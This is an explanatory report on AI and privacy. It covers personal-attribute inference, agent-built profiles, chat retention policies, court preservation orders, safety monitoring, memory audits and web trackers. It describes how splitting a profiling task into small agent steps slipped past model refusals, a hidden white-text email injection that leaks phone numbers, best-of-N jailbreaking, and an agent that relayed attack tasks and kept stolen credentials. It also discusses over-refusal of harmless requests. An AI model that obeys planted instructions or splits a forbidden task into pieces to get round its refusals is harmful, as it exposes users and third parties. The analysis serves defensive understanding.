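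*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well models could infer personal attributes, such as location, income and sex, from 520 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4, the best model tested, was right on its first guess about 85 per cent of the time. Commercial models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure probably understates the current risk.

It is hard for a model to refuse harmful requests to infer personal details without also refusing harmless ones, because both can look ordinary. A teacher might ask what a pupil's essay suggests about the pupil's first language, and a novelist might ask how old a narrator sounds. The same questions about a stranger's forum posts could reveal where she lives. OpenAI's 2024 rule on voices addressed this problem by naming the traits that GPT-4o should not guess, but the company's later personal-data scores include no separate result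 for how its models handle inferences from text.

Several inferred traits together may be enough to identify someone. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by having language models match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people, using datasets where the correct matches were already known. In the best case, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches with 90 per cent precision, while the best older method found almost none.

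The researchers needed to know the correct identities to check the matches, so some of their test accounts belonged to people who had publicly linked their own profiles. Such people may be easier to identify than someone who has taken care to stay hidden. Still, the study suggests that Dorota's pseudonymous posts on the patients' forum could be traced to her. Even at 90 per cent precision, one in ten matches is wrong, and a person wrongly linked to posts about an illness may not know why people are treating them differently.

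### Profiles assembled from public pages

Chen and colleagues studied what happens when a model can search the web and combine what it finds. They recruited 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference and gave each system only a person's name and main affiliation. They tested ordinary chatbots with and without search, the "deep research" modes that some companies sell, and their own agent, IcebergExplorer, which uses a commercial model to repeatedly search, read and update a profile. People then checked every fact. The table shows some of the results.

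| System | Model | Refusals | Facts reported per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without search | GPT-4o | 10% | 3.7 | 0% |
| Chatbot without search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 3.3 | 7% |
| Chatbot with search and reasoning | GPT-4o | 0% | 9.2 | 92% |
| Chatbot with search and reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 16.9 | 4% |
| Google's deep research mode | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | none | none |
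| IcebergExplorer | GPT-4o | 30% | 70.3 | 92% |
| IcebergExplorer | GPT-4.1 | 3% | 100.7 | 79% |
| IcebergExplorer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 95.9 | 93% |
| Human experts | none | none | 15.4 | 100% |

The models refused most often without search, when they had almost no correct information to disclose. In some of those refusals, the model may only have been saying that it did not know the person. With search, none of the chatbots refused, and GPT-4o's answers became mostly accurate.

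Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests in Google's deep research mode. Inside the agent IcebergExplorer, the same model refused for only one person in 30 and produced about 89 correct facts on average. An agent of this kind gives the model a series of small jobs instead of asking for a dossier in a single request. Each job, such as judging whether a search result is relevant or picking out the facts on a page, resembles an ordinary office task.

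Chen and colleagues then added an instruction telling the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, and tested it at four stages with 389 to 586 requests at each. GPT-4o blocked 7 per cent of requests at one stage and none at the others, and the other models blocked none at any stage. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new Model Spec includes a note that models should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. That would apply to a model that splits up a forbidden task itself, but in these tests the user's software splits the task, and no single request looks forbidden.

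The people being profiled could do little about it either. The researchers hid instructions and false data in personal web pages to confuse the agent, but this worked in at most 0.23 per cent of cases.

In another experiment, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations let IcebergExplorer profile them. Using GPT-4.1, it found about 68 facts per person in six minutes on average, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of what it reported. It combined scattered posts about cafés and restaurants to work out one volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and rough level of wealth, none of which was on any single page. A PII filter would have found little to remove from those posts, and a model could have summarized any one of them without breaking a rule.

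The researchers claim over 90 per cent accuracy within ten minutes for under $3. The volunteer experiment matches the accuracy and the time, as do GPT-4o's results for the academics it did not refuse to profile. The other models missed either the accuracy or the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model for which the researchers give the cost, took about 21 minutes per academic, slightly longer than the human experts, and GPT-4.1 got about 21 facts wrong per academic. Many of the facts were harmless, such as professional achievements, which were among the largest categories. Academics also put far more about themselves online than most people do, so Chen and colleagues treat their results as a probable upper limit. A model would find much less about someone like Dorota, who appears online only in one old concert programme and a few forum posts.

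The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recognise such a sequence of requests more often. A provider can also look for patterns across an account, which a model answering one request cannot do. This would better protect the people being looked up, but users would have somewhat less privacy because the provider would examine more of what they type. Account monitoring would not cover someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

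It isn't obvious which requests for personal information models should refuse. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, 60 people rated a combined profile as more invasive than the separate facts that went into it. Their answers covered the whole scale on whether looking into public information was an invasion of privacy at all. A rule based on whether each fact is private would not stop a model from combining public facts into the kind of profile these people minded most. Forbidding such combinations would also rule out a good deal of ordinary research.

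### When refusal gets in the way

Journalists often combine public facts about people in their work. For example, a reporter who suspects that a councillor owns the land the council is about to buy needs to connect a name, an address and a company. Historians, lawyers tracing a witness and researchers studying data brokers have similar needs. Yet OpenAI's restriction on sensitive personal data has no exception for informational or historical purposes. In the mayor example, the model may ask why the user wants to make contact, but a stalker can easily claim to be a reporter.

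Even an accurate model would refuse many more harmless questions than harmful ones if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that one in a thousand questions about a named person comes from someone who means harm, and that a model refuses 95 per cent of those questions and 2 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 questions, it would refuse 95 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. Refusing that many harmless questions may be acceptable when the request is for a home address. It's harder to justify for a councillor's business interests, which are supposed to be open to scrutiny.

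Developers have started to take needless refusals seriously. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. The Spec treats needless refusals as violations, so such tests could measure them alongside disclosures of private information. A useful result for privacy would give both rates for the same kind of request, as OpenAI did for voices in 2024.

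Refusal also obstructs people who want to know what a chatbot would reveal about them. A chatbot usually cannot tell whether the person asking about Dorota Wilk is Dorota Wilk, so a model that protects her from strangers has to refuse her as well. If she asks for her own number and the chatbot declines, she won't know whether the model has the number, could find it with a search, or would give it to someone who asked for a piano tuner in Aldermouth. Staufer and Morehouse's audit tool had models complete sentences about a person instead of answering direct questions. IcebergExplorer can also be used to check what a model would reveal about someone, and Chen and colleagues used its reports to help volunteers get the original pages taken down.

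## What happens to users' conversations, and what do the privacy settings change?

A chatbot that declines to reveal private details still receives many of them from its users. When a user pastes in her sister's medical letter for a summary, the provider receives the letter too. What the provider does with it depends on which product she used, how she set up her account, and whether safety software flagged the conversation.

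### One chat from entry to deletion

Suppose she has a personal Claude account. Her browser encrypts the letter before sending it to Anthropic's servers, which decrypt it because the model can only summarize readable text. Anthropic stores the conversation, and she can reopen it the next day.

Automated classifiers check conversations for breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. A medical letter would normally pass. If the classifiers flagged the chat, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

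If users leave the training setting on, Anthropic may train on their chats and can keep them for up to five years, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of six developers' policies. If they turn the setting off, it can keep them for up to 30 days. When users delete a chat, it disappears from their history at once and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days.

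At some companies, people read some users' chats to help improve the models. Google and OpenAI both say they do this, and both advise users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for three years, without linking them to the user's account.

OpenAI also cuts that link before training on ChatGPT conversations. According to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic does the same for chats that users send as feedback. The text can still identify people. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from what the workers shared. Cutting the link makes later deletion harder, because the company can no longer find the chat through the account.

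Of the six developers, only Microsoft said in its policies that it removes specific details from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data. A few months after the researchers collected their documents, OpenAI published an overview for consumers that also mentions filtering.

She could have used a temporary chat, which stays out of her history, though the provider still stores it for a while. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps its incognito threads for 24 hours.

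### Six developers' policies in May 2025

King and colleagues studied what an ordinary user could find out about this process at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. For each company, they started from the main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account to look for other documents the chatbot directed users to. They sorted the contents of the resulting 28 documents by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's work.

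Their finding that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default is better supported for some developers than for others. Neither Amazon's privacy policy nor that of its cloud business mentions AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot's interface. When the study began, Anthropic trained on chats only if users opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out, and the researchers updated their findings before publication.

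The paper's comparison table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely and the other three companies as not doing so. According to the text, however, all six appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Both can be true if the table covers only ordinary chats. Other cells are harder to reconcile with the text. Google offers an opt-out according to the table, but the text gives no clear way to use one. Amazon accepts users aged 13 and over according to the text but not the table. These inconsistencies don't affect the main findings, but it would be unwise to quote a cell without checking it.

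The researchers also concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google trains on chats from 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had no separate rule for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that these companies treat teenagers' chats like anyone else's. That inference is reasonable, but it is less certain than the finding about Google, which states its policy explicitly. Microsoft has teenage users and excludes their chats from training. Anthropic does not allow users under 18, though it did not require proof of age at sign-up.

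A user who read only the main privacy policies would have missed much of this. In nearly every case, the researchers found that a help page or product notice described practices the main policy left out. For OpenAI alone, they had to read six documents. Under California law, a privacy policy is supposed to describe comprehensively what a company does with personal information, so spreading the description across several documents may be a legal problem as well as an inconvenience.

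The study covers what companies wrote, and its authors did not test whether the companies behaved accordingly.

### Defaults and retention periods in late 2026

King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which businesses get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. A customer's tier depends on having a commercial contract, although King and colleagues call the better-protected group "paying customers". Anthropic counts Claude Pro and Max as consumer plans, so people who pay for them every month still have to find the setting that controls training.

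The table draws on the companies' current pages and the two studies. For entries dated May 2025, the company may have changed its rules since.

| Product | Customers | Does the provider train on chats by default? | How long does it keep them? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Consumers | Yes, with an opt-out | Up to 5 years with training on, up to 30 days with it off | Late 2025 |
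| ChatGPT, personal plans | Consumers | Yes, with an opt-out | No fixed limit; normally up to 30 days after the user deletes them | May 2025 and October 2026 |
| Gemini app | Consumers | Yes, with an opt-out | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses; 3 years for chats that reviewers have read | May 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Consumers | Yes, with an opt-out; not for users under 18 | A limited period | May 2025 |
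| Meta AI | Consumers | Yes, with no clear opt-out | As long as Meta needs them for its products, the law or its interests | May 2025 |
| Claude API, most models | Businesses | No | Not kept by default | December 2026 |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | Businesses | No | At least 30 days, unless the customer has a special arrangement | December 2026 |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Businesses | No | Not kept after the answer | August 2026 |
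| Gemini API | Businesses | Depends on the plan | 55 days | October 2026 |

Anthropic's pages for businesses are not entirely consistent. Anthropic writes in *API and data retention* that by default it does not retain conversations with most of its models. But the setting that turns on 30-day retention is labelled "Standard data retention", and Anthropic told customers in 2026 that a new 30-day rule would change nothing for businesses without a zero-retention arrangement, which suggests that it already kept their conversations for 30 days. A business that needs certainty would be safer with the retention period written into its contract.

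OpenAI lets qualifying organizations choose how long it keeps their data, according to its page *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. A shop whose help bot runs on OpenAI's model may therefore have negotiated good terms or none, and its customers can't tell which from the chat window.

### What an opt-out leaves untouched

The training setting controls only whether the provider can use a chat to train its models. Even when this is turned off, the provider still stores the chat, checks it for misuse, and may let staff read it. Saved memories, which carry details from one conversation into later ones, have separate settings.

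Anthropic will use conversations flagged in safety review for model improvement even if the user has opted out, according to a privacy policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The company's stated purposes are to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies and advance safety research. Most chats are never flagged, but classifiers look for subjects such as violence, so the exception is likely to include some of the conversations users would least want reused.

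Feedback is another exception, and it is easier to trigger by accident. If the woman clicks the thumbs-up under the summary, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, including the letter, for up to five years and may train on it. When Gemini users send feedback, Google also receives their last 24 hours of chats, even if they have turned off the Keep Activity setting, and may use them to improve the product.

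Opting out also doesn't remove what a model learned from a user's chats if the model has already finished training on them.

Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026 and found that only six documented a way for users to refuse human review. Companies documented the default state for only 40 per cent of all the privacy settings and request procedures the researchers recorded, and for 19 per cent of opt-outs that require a request to the company. The researchers used a language model to collect the pages and then checked them by hand. They viewed everything from the United States and could not see all the settings that require a login or a business contract, so the number of controls may be somewhat higher. Like the Stanford study, theirs records what companies document and does not test whether the controls work.

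### A court order to keep deleted chats

Retention periods have an exception for legal obligations, which can be broad. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The Times wanted the output as evidence, and the news publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete those chats afterwards.

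While the order was in force, OpenAI had to keep temporary chats and copies of conversations that users had deleted from their own view. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. OpenAI said that it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The company's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. It then resumed deleting chats within 30 days, but still had to keep the data it had preserved since the spring.

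In a related dispute over evidence, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had kept them under its normal retention practices, so handing them over also exposed people who had never deleted anything.

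The preservation order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention. For those API customers, OpenAI had no ordinary logs to preserve. A court order can override a provider's promise to delete text within 30 days if the order comes before the deletion. Text that the provider never stored is much safer from a later order, although a court could in principle require the company to start storing such text.

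### Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models

Zero data retention was the strongest promise on offer, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew it for its best models, Claude Fable 5, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect on 9 June, the company would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

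The change was narrower than the court order. It did not apply to text that customers had already sent to older models, which stayed available on the old terms. To use Fable 5, the newest model, a business with a zero-retention arrangement had to switch on 30-day retention for a particular workspace and accept the terms. The API rejected requests to Fable 5 from workspaces that hadn't done so. Consumers noticed no difference, because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

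Anthropic's reason was that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the current version of its rule, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Each variation may look harmless or simply odd. With a month of logs, a monitor could identify them as a single attack, which it could not do if each request were deleted once answered. Attackers can similarly spread espionage and extortion campaigns over several accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted about 50 organizations.

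Anthropic said it would not train on the retained data without permission. By default, none of its staff can read the conversations. If the automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

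The stated purpose has become slightly broader. In June, Anthropic said it retained the text "for trust and safety purposes". The wording on the current page is "to support our safety work", which could also cover research. The change may only reflect an editor's preference.

### Customers' objections and the present rule

Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned professionals in those fields about the change before they put another sensitive document into Fable 5. Lawyers must still keep their clients' information confidential, even if an AI company wants to look for hackers.

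Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and described their objections in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Many accepted the safety reasons for keeping data but could not accept Anthropic holding it. If another company held their sensitive data, they would have to notify all their own customers and update contracts. They also needed any human reviewer to be one of their own employees, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports.

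On 19 August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible API customers, including for its most advanced models. Axios compared this policy with Anthropic's in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks are visible only across several interactions, and it developed a system called Private Safety Processing to address them. The customer's text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems look for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Its staff cannot see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned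 to start rolling it out in September.

Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta. The data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's keys, and the customer pays for the storage. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor responses, and the customer's security team investigates. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's own deployment of Claude, the cloud provider runs the monitoring instead.

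Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for which the company still keeps data for at least 30 days by default. A business whose legal duties make this difficult can apply for the customer-held version. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible businesses use the Fable models with full zero retention for their own internal work, but it can withdraw this permission at any time.

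Anthropic calls the new arrangement a form of zero data retention, and explains on its developer page that "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. This changes the term's meaning, because under the older version no copy existed once the model had answered. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected before the launch that where a copy is kept is a separate question from whether one exists. A thief could still steal a copy from a hospital's own cloud, or a court could order the hospital to hand it over. But hospitals already hold medical letters under rules written for the purpose, and the sister would probably prefer that only the hospital had hers, rather than an AI company as well.

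These events support Anthropic's claim that a monitor needs a stretch of past traffic, but not its original choice to hold that traffic itself, since within three months it had announced a design that didn't require this. Neither company has published how many attacks such monitoring catches, or how many it would miss with a week of data instead of a month.

### The exceptions to zero

Even under the older kind of zero retention, developers keep some data. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because American law requires it to report such material.

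A careful business is most likely to lose zero-retention protection for technical reasons. Some features can't work without storing data. Anthropic keeps jobs in its batch service for 29 days, uploaded files until someone deletes them or they expire, and data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. The newer versions of its web search tool run code to filter results, so they aren't eligible for zero retention unless a developer changes a default setting. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features. A company with a valid zero-retention agreement could therefore lose its protection for some data because a programmer switched on web search.

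### When companies tell the police

The police can obtain stored chats with a warrant, as they can emails. Companies also report some users to the police without being asked. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) call this "proactive referral".

In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company told the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not notify the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

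Many people write frightening things to a chatbot and never act on them. Lowering the threshold for reporting conversations, which is natural to want after Tumbler Ridge, would send the police to more of their homes. Two cases aren't enough to determine where the threshold should be. That would require knowing how many conversations each company flags, how many it reports, and how many of those reports involve a real danger, and companies have largely not published these figures.

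Cheon and colleagues compared the policies of six large American AI companies with eight criteria, drawn mostly from the rules for therapists, health records and private communications. All the legal rules they used allow someone to break a confidence only if there is a serious threat and the decision is based on facts or a good-faith judgment, so the researchers treated both conditions as essential. Only California's rules for psychotherapists also require an identifiable victim. The researchers presumed that this condition would apply, and a company could set it aside only under narrow exceptions it had published in advance.

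Three evaluators then read 27 public documents and found that no company disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report someone, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. Companies also tend to have a broad clause about sharing data in one document and a narrower notice about safety in another, and none explained which takes precedence. A user who read only the narrow notice could reasonably believe that a company would report only an imminent threat to life, while the broad clause might permit much more. The study covers published rules, so it can't show whether companies apply careful standards in private. It also starts from a moral position, which the researchers openly defend, that a company should use conversations only to answer them unless it can justify another use.

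The training settings don't affect any of this. Deleting the chat may not help either, because a company can keep flagged conversations for longer than others. When a business holds its own logs, its own staff receive the alerts and Anthropic's staff cannot read the text. Ordinary consumers' chats are the most exposed to referral, and these users are also the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

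### Servers that the operator cannot read

Customer-held storage still requires some trust in the provider. The provider's monitoring software can't find patterns in text it can't decrypt, so it has to read the customer's conversations, and the customer has to trust that no employee can see what it reads or secretly change what it does. Confidential computing uses hardware to replace part of this trust. A processor keeps a program and its data in an isolated area that the machine's administrators can't inspect, and lets outsiders verify which program is running.

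Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests from iPhones and other Apple devices that are too demanding for the device. When a server starts, its hardware computes a short code, called a measurement, from the software it has loaded. Changing one line of the software would change the measurement. In a step called attestation, the server signs the measurement with a key built into its hardware. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public log of software releases. It encrypts the request only if it finds a match, using keys that belong to the servers it has checked.

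Apple designed the servers to keep nothing after they reply, and left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder for an attacker to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it and run it on their own Macs, and offers rewards of up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

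Meta and Google followed in 2025. Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have AI summarize their unread messages, which Meta otherwise cannot read because WhatsApp encrypts them from one phone to another. The system uses the confidential modes of commercial processors, a relay run by an outside company, and a log of software measurements kept by an outside party. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings.

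The security firm NCC Group examined Google's system before its launch in November 2025. It found several weaknesses, including one in the relay that might have let an observer use timing to link users to their requests. It concluded that the design tightly limited outsiders' access to users' data, unless Google as an organization decided otherwise. Apple and Google each make both the servers' security hardware and the software it verifies, so users have to trust that the company has not kept a way to forge the verification.

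Attestation shows only that a server is running a particular program. Someone still has to read that program to find out whether it leaks data. Publishing the software makes this possible, but few people have the skill or the time, and each new release has to be checked again.

Physical access is a further weakness. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attacker has to open the machine, which most criminals can't do but the data centre's operator can. The researchers did not target Apple's hardware. Meta's system uses the kind of processors they attacked, so its privacy depends partly on guards, locks and checks on staff.

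For the woman with the medical letter, such a system would still be a large improvement on a training switch, because it would protect her sister without either of them changing a setting. But the system is harder to combine with the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI want for their strongest models. If a server keeps no record of requests, the provider can't detect that someone has sent 500 versions of the same one. To have both privacy and monitoring, a provider would have to run the monitor inside the isolated hardware, store a few weeks of encrypted traffic for it to analyze, and publish enough of the monitor's code for outsiders to check what it reports. Attackers could then study that code too.

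## Do memory, connected accounts and analytics work as the documents say?

Outsiders can rarely check what a company does with the chats on its servers, but they can test some features. Users can download what ChatGPT has remembered about them, and they can use a browser to record what a chat website sends to other companies. Anthropic has published enough about its analytics tool for other researchers to build a copy.

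### What ChatGPT saved

OpenAI launched the first version of ChatGPT's memory in April 2024. The model wrote short notes about the user, and the software gave it these notes in later chats. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked it to.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's statements with real accounts. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained their ChatGPT data through the GDPR's right of access and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of these users. The data showed when ChatGPT had written each memory, so the researchers could trace each one to the message that prompted it.

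They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in 84 of them, or 4 per cent. ChatGPT had saved the other 96 per cent without a detected request. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The 96 per cent figure may be a little too high, because the search terms the researchers list are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

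OpenAI's promise was about sensitive details. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label every memory using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28 per cent as containing personal data and 7 per cent as containing data from the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion. About a third of the participants had health information in their memories. Even if all 84 requested memories were sensitive, about 60 of the roughly 144 special-category memories would have been saved without a request.

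The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 English memories and agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, but on average they agreed with GPT-4o only 74 per cent of the time. A sample of 100 would contain only about seven special-category memories, too few to show how well the model recognises them. The true share of such memories could be well above or below 7 per cent. It is unlikely to be zero, since one memory quoted in the paper records that an Italian-speaking user has rheumatoid arthritis.

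Estimates of how often memories contain health information vary widely. Health details appear in about 4 per cent of the memories that Dash and colleagues studied, while *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports sensitive health disclosures in 41 per cent of memory entries in a different set of ChatGPT exports. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used the much narrower category of medical records and found 23 among 12,112 memories from 766 users, or 0.2 per cent. GPT-5 labelled the memories, and Garimella calls the work a first pass that still needs manual checking. Most of the memories were mundane, but one contained a student's database password and another listed six psychiatric drugs, most with doses.

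It is unclear how much personal data OpenAI's training kept out of ChatGPT's memory. Dash and colleagues built models that imitated ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to all the users' messages, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. Between 32 and 35 per cent of their notes contained personal data, compared with 28 per cent of ChatGPT's. The gap would probably be wider if ChatGPT had been strongly avoiding such data, although the imitating models learned from ChatGPT's own choices and may have copied any avoidance. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, health disclosures were about twice as common in memory entries as in conversation logs.

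Garimella also found identifying details about other people, such as children's names and ages and spouses' employers, in 703 memories from more than a quarter of the users. If the woman with the medical letter had used ChatGPT, it could have saved her sister's diagnosis too.

### Memory since June 2026

OpenAI has since changed both the feature and its description. Its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." But *Your Year with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's page about an end-of-year feature, still says that the company trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless asked. A user who read only the end-of-year page would expect more protection than the help page describes.

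In the newer system, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced in June 2026, a background process reads many past chats and keeps an updated account of the user, rather than relying on notes written during a conversation. For example, it changes "is going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore". Users can review a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details. An outsider who counted the entries in this summary, as Dash and colleagues counted saved memories, could therefore miss some of what ChatGPT uses.

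Deletion has also become more complicated. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any file that contains it, then remove it from the summary and from connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" button leaves the original source in place. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of long-term memory in several commercial assistants, cites user complaints that deleted memories kept affecting answers. In OpenAI's products for healthcare organizations, memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it.

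### Hidden instructions in connected accounts

ChatGPT's memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail. A connector links an assistant to an outside account and lets the model search a mailbox or calendar when the user asks a question. This exposes the account to prompt injection by anyone who can send the user an email.

Suppose one of Dorota's customers connects a mailbox and asks the assistant to summarize the week's messages. An attacker has sent the customer an email with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background. It tells the model to find all the phone numbers in the mailbox and open a web address with the numbers added to the end. The model receives the customer's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text. If it follows the hidden instruction, the attacker's server receives the numbers as part of the page request. Dorota's number leaks even though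 it was never in any training data. A model trained to refuse strangers who ask for private information might not recognise this as such a request.

The attack needs access to private data, text that the attacker controls, and a way to send the data out. The attacker can hide the instruction in a web page or an email. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but they can also block the ways a model could send data out. For example, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that once ChatGPT has used a connector, it can browse only cached pages, which are saved copies. Opening a saved copy sends nothing to the attacker's server, so this protection works even when the model follows the hidden instruction. However, ChatGPT then can't open live web pages for the user. The measure also doesn't cover other ways to send data out, such as an email from the assistant or a link in its answer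 that the user clicks.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 99.79 per cent robustness against prompt injection. If this is the share of test attacks that the model resisted, about one in 476 succeeded. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 88 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send the same email to thousands of people. The score is still good for someone whose assistant reads a few ordinary web pages, but it is less reassuring if the assistant reads every incoming email, since anyone who knows the address can try an attack.

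### Trackers on chat websites

A chatbot's website can also send user data to other companies without an attacker being involved. Many commercial websites include scripts from advertising and analytics companies, which typically report each page's title and address to those companies. On a shoe shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot often gives each conversation a title that summarizes what the user asked, and the same scripts then report that title.

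In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 chat platforms in May 2026. Twenty-five were for general use and 17 were for education, health or legal questions. They opened free accounts from the United States, accepted cookies, entered prompts and recorded the traffic. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine of these also sent the user's exact words.

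The nine were Writesonic, You.com, ZenoChat, Kimi, SciSpace, EduBrain, Answer.AI, iAsk and its companion mode, which the researchers counted separately. The twelve that sent only titles were ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Manus, ChatOn, PolyBuzz, QuillBot, Genspark, AI Lawyer, Elicit and TheLawGPT. Many also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracking company link the conversation to a person. AI Lawyer, for example, sent the title and the email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

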